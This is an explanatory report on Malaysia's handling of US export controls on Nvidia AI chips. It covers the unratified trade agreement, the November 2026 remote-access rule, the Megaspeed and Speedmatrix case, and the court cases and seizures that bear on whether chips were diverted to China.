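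Its answer on Article 5.2 was weaker. It described the article as mere cooperation, which leaves out the promise to align with *all* American export controls. The reference to Malaysia's regulatory process lets Malaysia choose how to align, but is hard to read as letting it choose whether to align. If the agreement had taken effect, Washington could have argued that the July directive's narrow weapons test fell short of it.

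Tengku Zafrul defended the agreement to lawmakers as "the best possible outcome" and a matter of "geopolitical reality", as quoted by BRICS Info. MITI later presented it as a defence against American tariffs, not a trade agreement Malaysia had sought, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). Before leaving office, Tengku Zafrul acknowledged that the deal was lopsided (Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*).

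### Signed but not in force

The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed in writing that they had completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agreed. Malaysia had not ratified it by 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court removed the tariff threat the agreement was meant to relieve by ruling that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them.

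In March 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the US trade pact (ART) "null and void" (The Star, *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). But RANE noted that neither side had given the written notice needed to terminate it. By July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). The government had apparently decided to keep open the option of ratifying the pact.

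Malaysia is among 14 economies facing proposed US duties under the Trade Act of 1974, and it has until March 2027 to negotiate. It wants to hold the total at 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Johari argued that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early (Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026)). He said that without a concession, a proposed 18% duty over excess production capacity could be added to an existing 10% duty over forced labour, for a total of 28% (The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026)).

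As of early December 2026, Malaysia was citing an agreement that had never required it to follow American export controls. It still had reason to cooperate on chips, because the US government would also decide the tariffs on Malaysian goods.

### The response to the November 2026 rule

In November 2026 Malaysia came under new scrutiny over allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 12 November, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies planning new ones would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they would bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This would fill part of the gap in Malaysia's records, but the plan as Johari described it did not mention the customers who rent the chips. The new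 American control on remote access depends on information about those customers.

Asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Johari said that if it had bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Less than a week later, the government was investigating the subsidiary. MITI was also checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia.

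On 18 November, Johari told data centres to comply with the new American rule and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had communicated them. He still wanted Washington to clarify the licensing process and the treatment of services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He presented the rule as giving investors "clear direction", AsiaOne reported, and did not publicly contest Washington's right to impose it.

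After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reported MITI's correction that only two of the three companies listed under Malaysia were Malaysian. The planned advice went further than the listing, which restricts the supply of American goods but not leases of floor space. It closely resembled the cooperation on the Entity List that Article 5.2 of the trade agreement called for, though the agreement was not in force.

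### Lenders moved first

Banks reacted before the rule took effect. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. A data centre can't earn money from AI computing without chips, and one executive said that once Washington starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you." These are estimates from unnamed bankers, but stock market investors also reacted. YTL Power, which had been confident in January 2025, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, within days as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

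The losses largely followed the pattern RHB had predicted for the AI Diffusion Rule. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers, or had no clear way to comply with the American rules, could struggle to find funding.

A former manager of a Malaysian project, now in Shanghai, was gloomier and said that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". Part of that capacity may never have been firm. The same source said that, to lock in the price, operators sometimes reserved more electricity than they needed. Data centres that mostly serve social media and online shopping may also suffer less.

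### A list of importers, and Anwar's limit

On 1 December 2026 Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". With the names, the government could track shipments in a public registry and check whether the chips had been moved elsewhere, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

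Twenty months after Tengku Zafrul set up a task force to tighten controls on Nvidia chips, Malaysia still lacked basic records. Washington may not have a complete list of buyers either. Nvidia and the companies that sell its servers would probably have to supply most of the names of those who bought before the November rule. Malaysia could also collect the information itself by requiring a licence or declaration for imports.

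Anwar told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States, but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times reported that he had told Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila.

Anwar presented the American condition as a private investor's choice about where to sell its products, and compared it to a Saudi oil investor's demand that the oil be sent home for processing. He said China could ask the same of its own companies. This framing lets Malaysia accept terms from both powers without endorsing either one's policy towards the other.

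Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule covers AI chips sent there. A Chinese company could be free to build a factory in Penang and still be unable to rent a thousand H100s in Johor. BIS can enforce that restriction without Malaysia's agreement, through the companies that supply the chips.

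## How strong is the evidence that chips reached China through Malaysia?

People have almost certainly tried to smuggle AI servers through Malaysia, and American prosecutors allege that some chips reached China that way. Nobody has published a reliable count. Much of the evidence commentators cite for smuggling, including the jump in Malaysia's chip imports and the work of Chinese engineers in its data centres, is also consistent with business that was legal at the time.

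### Import figures

Malaysia bought US$6.45 billion of graphics processors (GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) from Taiwan between January and April 2025, compared with US$4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The April figure was 3,400% above the 2023 level, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*.

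An X user extracted these numbers from Taiwan's trade statistics. They are imprecise because the published customs categories combine AI servers with cheap laptops. But Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 were about fifteen times those of a year earlier. Laptops are unlikely to explain an increase that large, so most of it was probably AI hardware.

Chip exports to Malaysia began to climb in late 2023, just after Washington tightened its controls on China. The timing looks suspicious, but Chinese companies that could no longer buy chips had as much reason to rent them abroad as to smuggle them. Buyers in Malaysia also had a lawful reason to hurry in early 2025, because companies would have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May. A post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* raised the possibility of a rush before the deadline,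 as well as that of onward shipment to other countries.

By a rough calculation, Malaysia could have used all these chips itself. At an assumed US$40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, US$6.45 billion buys about 160,000 chips. They would need around 300 megawatts, less than a third of Malaysia's data-centre capacity in 2025. But the totals would look much the same if smugglers had sent 5% of the chips, about 8,000, to China.

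To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would have to compare the chips delivered with the chips running in Malaysia. They could match serial numbers in the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers against the machines in each data centre, and check whether the centre's electricity use fits the number of chips. A large gap that chips in storage could not explain would point to smuggling. Malaysia's export statistics would help less, because smugglers mislabel their goods. Taiwan's figures for exports to Malaysia can also miss servers that go to Singapore first, which is the route at issue in the best-known court case.

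### The Singapore prosecution

In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where AI servers would end up. According to preliminary police findings, servers from the American companies Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Nvidia was not a subject of the investigation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today (*US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand*).

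The case has grown a great deal since:

- On 1 July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies and brought further charges against individuals, four of whom now faced trial. The authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million. Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, still described the servers as ones that "may have contained" controlled chips.
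- On 6 July one of the accused received nine more charges. Prosecutors allege that he spent over S$38 million of the proceeds on a house, according to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*.
- On 13 November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a company director, over 917 servers, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported.

The police allege that two companies obtained those 917 servers from a Singapore supplier, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The case brought the number charged to five people and six companies, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held eight GPUs, a common number, the transactions covered about 7,300 chips.

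These charges are unproven, and the main one is fraud by false representation. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused lied to a supplier, but not that any server reached China. A buyer with an ordinary customer in Johor would have little reason to lie, so convictions would make it more likely that servers were diverted to China. But a buyer might also lie to hide that the customer was a Chinese company planning to use the servers in Malaysia.

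Malaysia has added little to the public evidence. Bernama reported that in March 2025 MITI began checking whether the shipments from Singapore had broken Malaysian law. *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that police opened an investigation that April into whether Malaysia was a transit hub or local companies were acting as proxies. In July 2025 the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, said "So far, we have not found any" evidence of smuggling, according to The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*.

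By November 2026 the police had been investigating for nineteen months, and the home minister would not say whether they had found anything, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). The lack of a public finding is weak evidence that no smuggling took place, because Malaysia kept few records of the chips and their users.

### American charges and an airport seizure

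American prosecutors, unlike Singapore's, have alleged that chips reached China. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips there from a company in El Monte, California. The shipments allegedly went through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

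In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people accused of exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment alleged that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

Both cases concern chips sent on to China rather than used in Malaysia. They are better evidence of the route than the trade figures are, because an indictment has to describe particular shipments that prosecutors expect to prove in court. However, the Florida case involves only 400 chips, which would fit in fifty ordinary servers.

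The American government also cites much larger totals. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said seventeen defendants in six investigations had been charged with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The statement covers all routes to China and does not give Malaysia's share.

The best physical evidence from Malaysia itself is a seizure at Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 5 June 2026, when customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone. The shippers had declared them as computer components and had no permit to send them on. The goods were worth RM52.92 million including duties and taxes, or about US$180,000 per server, far more than office equipment would cost. Officers had detained one suspect by late June, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in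 KLIA* (2026).

Customs officials said the syndicate had listed Malaysia as a transit stop to get around restrictions. They described the origin and the destination each only as an Asian country and did not name the chipmaker, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Officials have not confirmed that the destination was China, though it is the obvious guess.

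The seizure also shows a problem with relying on import records. Goods in a free trade zone have not formally entered the country, so servers like these might never appear in Malaysia's import figures, and an import licence requirement might not cover them. Malaysia's export permit requirement does cover goods in transit, and investigators were using the law that imposes it.

### Chinese engineers and rented servers

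In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training AI models, and the company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the training. The engineers planned to take the finished models home.

If the report is accurate, a Chinese company gained access to advanced chips that never left Malaysia. Because the company only rented the servers, this did not necessarily break American law at the time. It could still have been illegal if, for example, the servers' owner was a front for the Chinese company and the supplier knew it, or if the work was for a weapons programme.

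MITI replied that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act, according to The Vibes' *Zero tolerance* (2025). In the statement that Fortune reported, the ministry said data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", but that nobody was allowed to circumvent export controls. Malaysia later said it had found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips. That finding is consistent with the Journal's story, because renting servers was not illicit.

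This kind of access may matter more to China than smuggling. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) described it as a newer workaround that is much harder to detect than moving hardware. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, argued that Washington should see Malaysia as more than a transshipment risk, because the country's choices about AI infrastructure will help determine whether the controls work.

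The quantities support that view. Three hundred servers with eight H100s each would hold 2,400 chips, six times as many as the Florida indictment alleges reached China. They would also exceed the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access control about threefold, so the supplier of such a data centre would now need a licence.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could matter more than all the other cases together because it bought so much. Through its affiliates, it imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, or about 115,000 chips at US$40,000 each, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg described the company as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business and the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

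The American government has confirmed the outline of its investigation:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed for possible export-control violations, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive.
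- The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.
- On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

The government has not said what the inspectors found. In the rule that put the companies on the list, BIS cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved in the diversion of advanced computing commodities". Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not say diversion had occurred. The site also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. BIS can list a company for the risk it poses as well as for what it has done.

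The listing is harder to interpret because it came seventeen months after the inspection, and only after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Megaspeed was not on the list. Bessent also accused Nvidia of selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS may have learned something new in those months, or acted on old findings under political pressure.

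Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. Speedmatrix had a financial arrangement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that BIS also put on the Entity List.

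Running chips in Johor for Alibaba would have been remote access, which the rules then allowed. But if Alibaba's money paid for the servers, investigators could ask whether Speedmatrix was the real buyer or was standing in for a Chinese company that needed a licence. Standing in for one would be a violation even if every chip stayed in Johor. Shipping the chips to China would be a separate and more serious violation, and no public document shows that Speedmatrix did that.

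Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs and check its compliance. A complete inventory by serial number, if outsiders can verify it, could largely settle whether the chips are still where Megaspeed says they are, but not who really bought them.

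On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", Teoh reported. But three days later, while its customs checks were under way, the trade ministry (MITI) said that officials' visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared".

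Prime Minister Anwar said the same day that there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. Customs was still checking, so he could only have meant that nobody had found any indication yet.

The governments may also have failed to share what they knew. Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in its own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Anwar said neither Singapore nor the United States had formally asked Malaysia for help.

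### Nvidia's denial and the estimates of smuggling

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, though he was speaking generally and did not mention Malaysia. The claim was too strong even then. Singapore had already charged three men over servers sent to Malaysia, and in June Nvidia itself stopped selling to Megaspeed. It would have been more accurate to say that nobody had publicly proved large-scale diversion.

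In a June 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The evidence is good enough to show that smuggling was happening, but the range is too wide to tell whether it was a minor or major source of China's computing power.

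Neither their estimate nor the Justice Department's "billions of dollars" is a figure for Malaysia alone. BIS's view of Malaysia in its November 2026 rule is a judgement about risk, not a count. Adding up the known cases doesn't produce a total either, because customs stopped the 72 servers at the airport, investigators have not publicly established where the 917 in the Singapore case ended up, and the chips in the Journal's story stayed in Malaysia.

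The location of Megaspeed's roughly 115,000 chips could change this assessment more than anything else. If most are still running in data centres outside China, the documented smuggling through Malaysia remains small. If a large share is missing, Malaysia could have been one of the main routes, but investigators would still have to determine which country the chips left from, because Megaspeed also had subsidiaries in Indonesia and Thailand.
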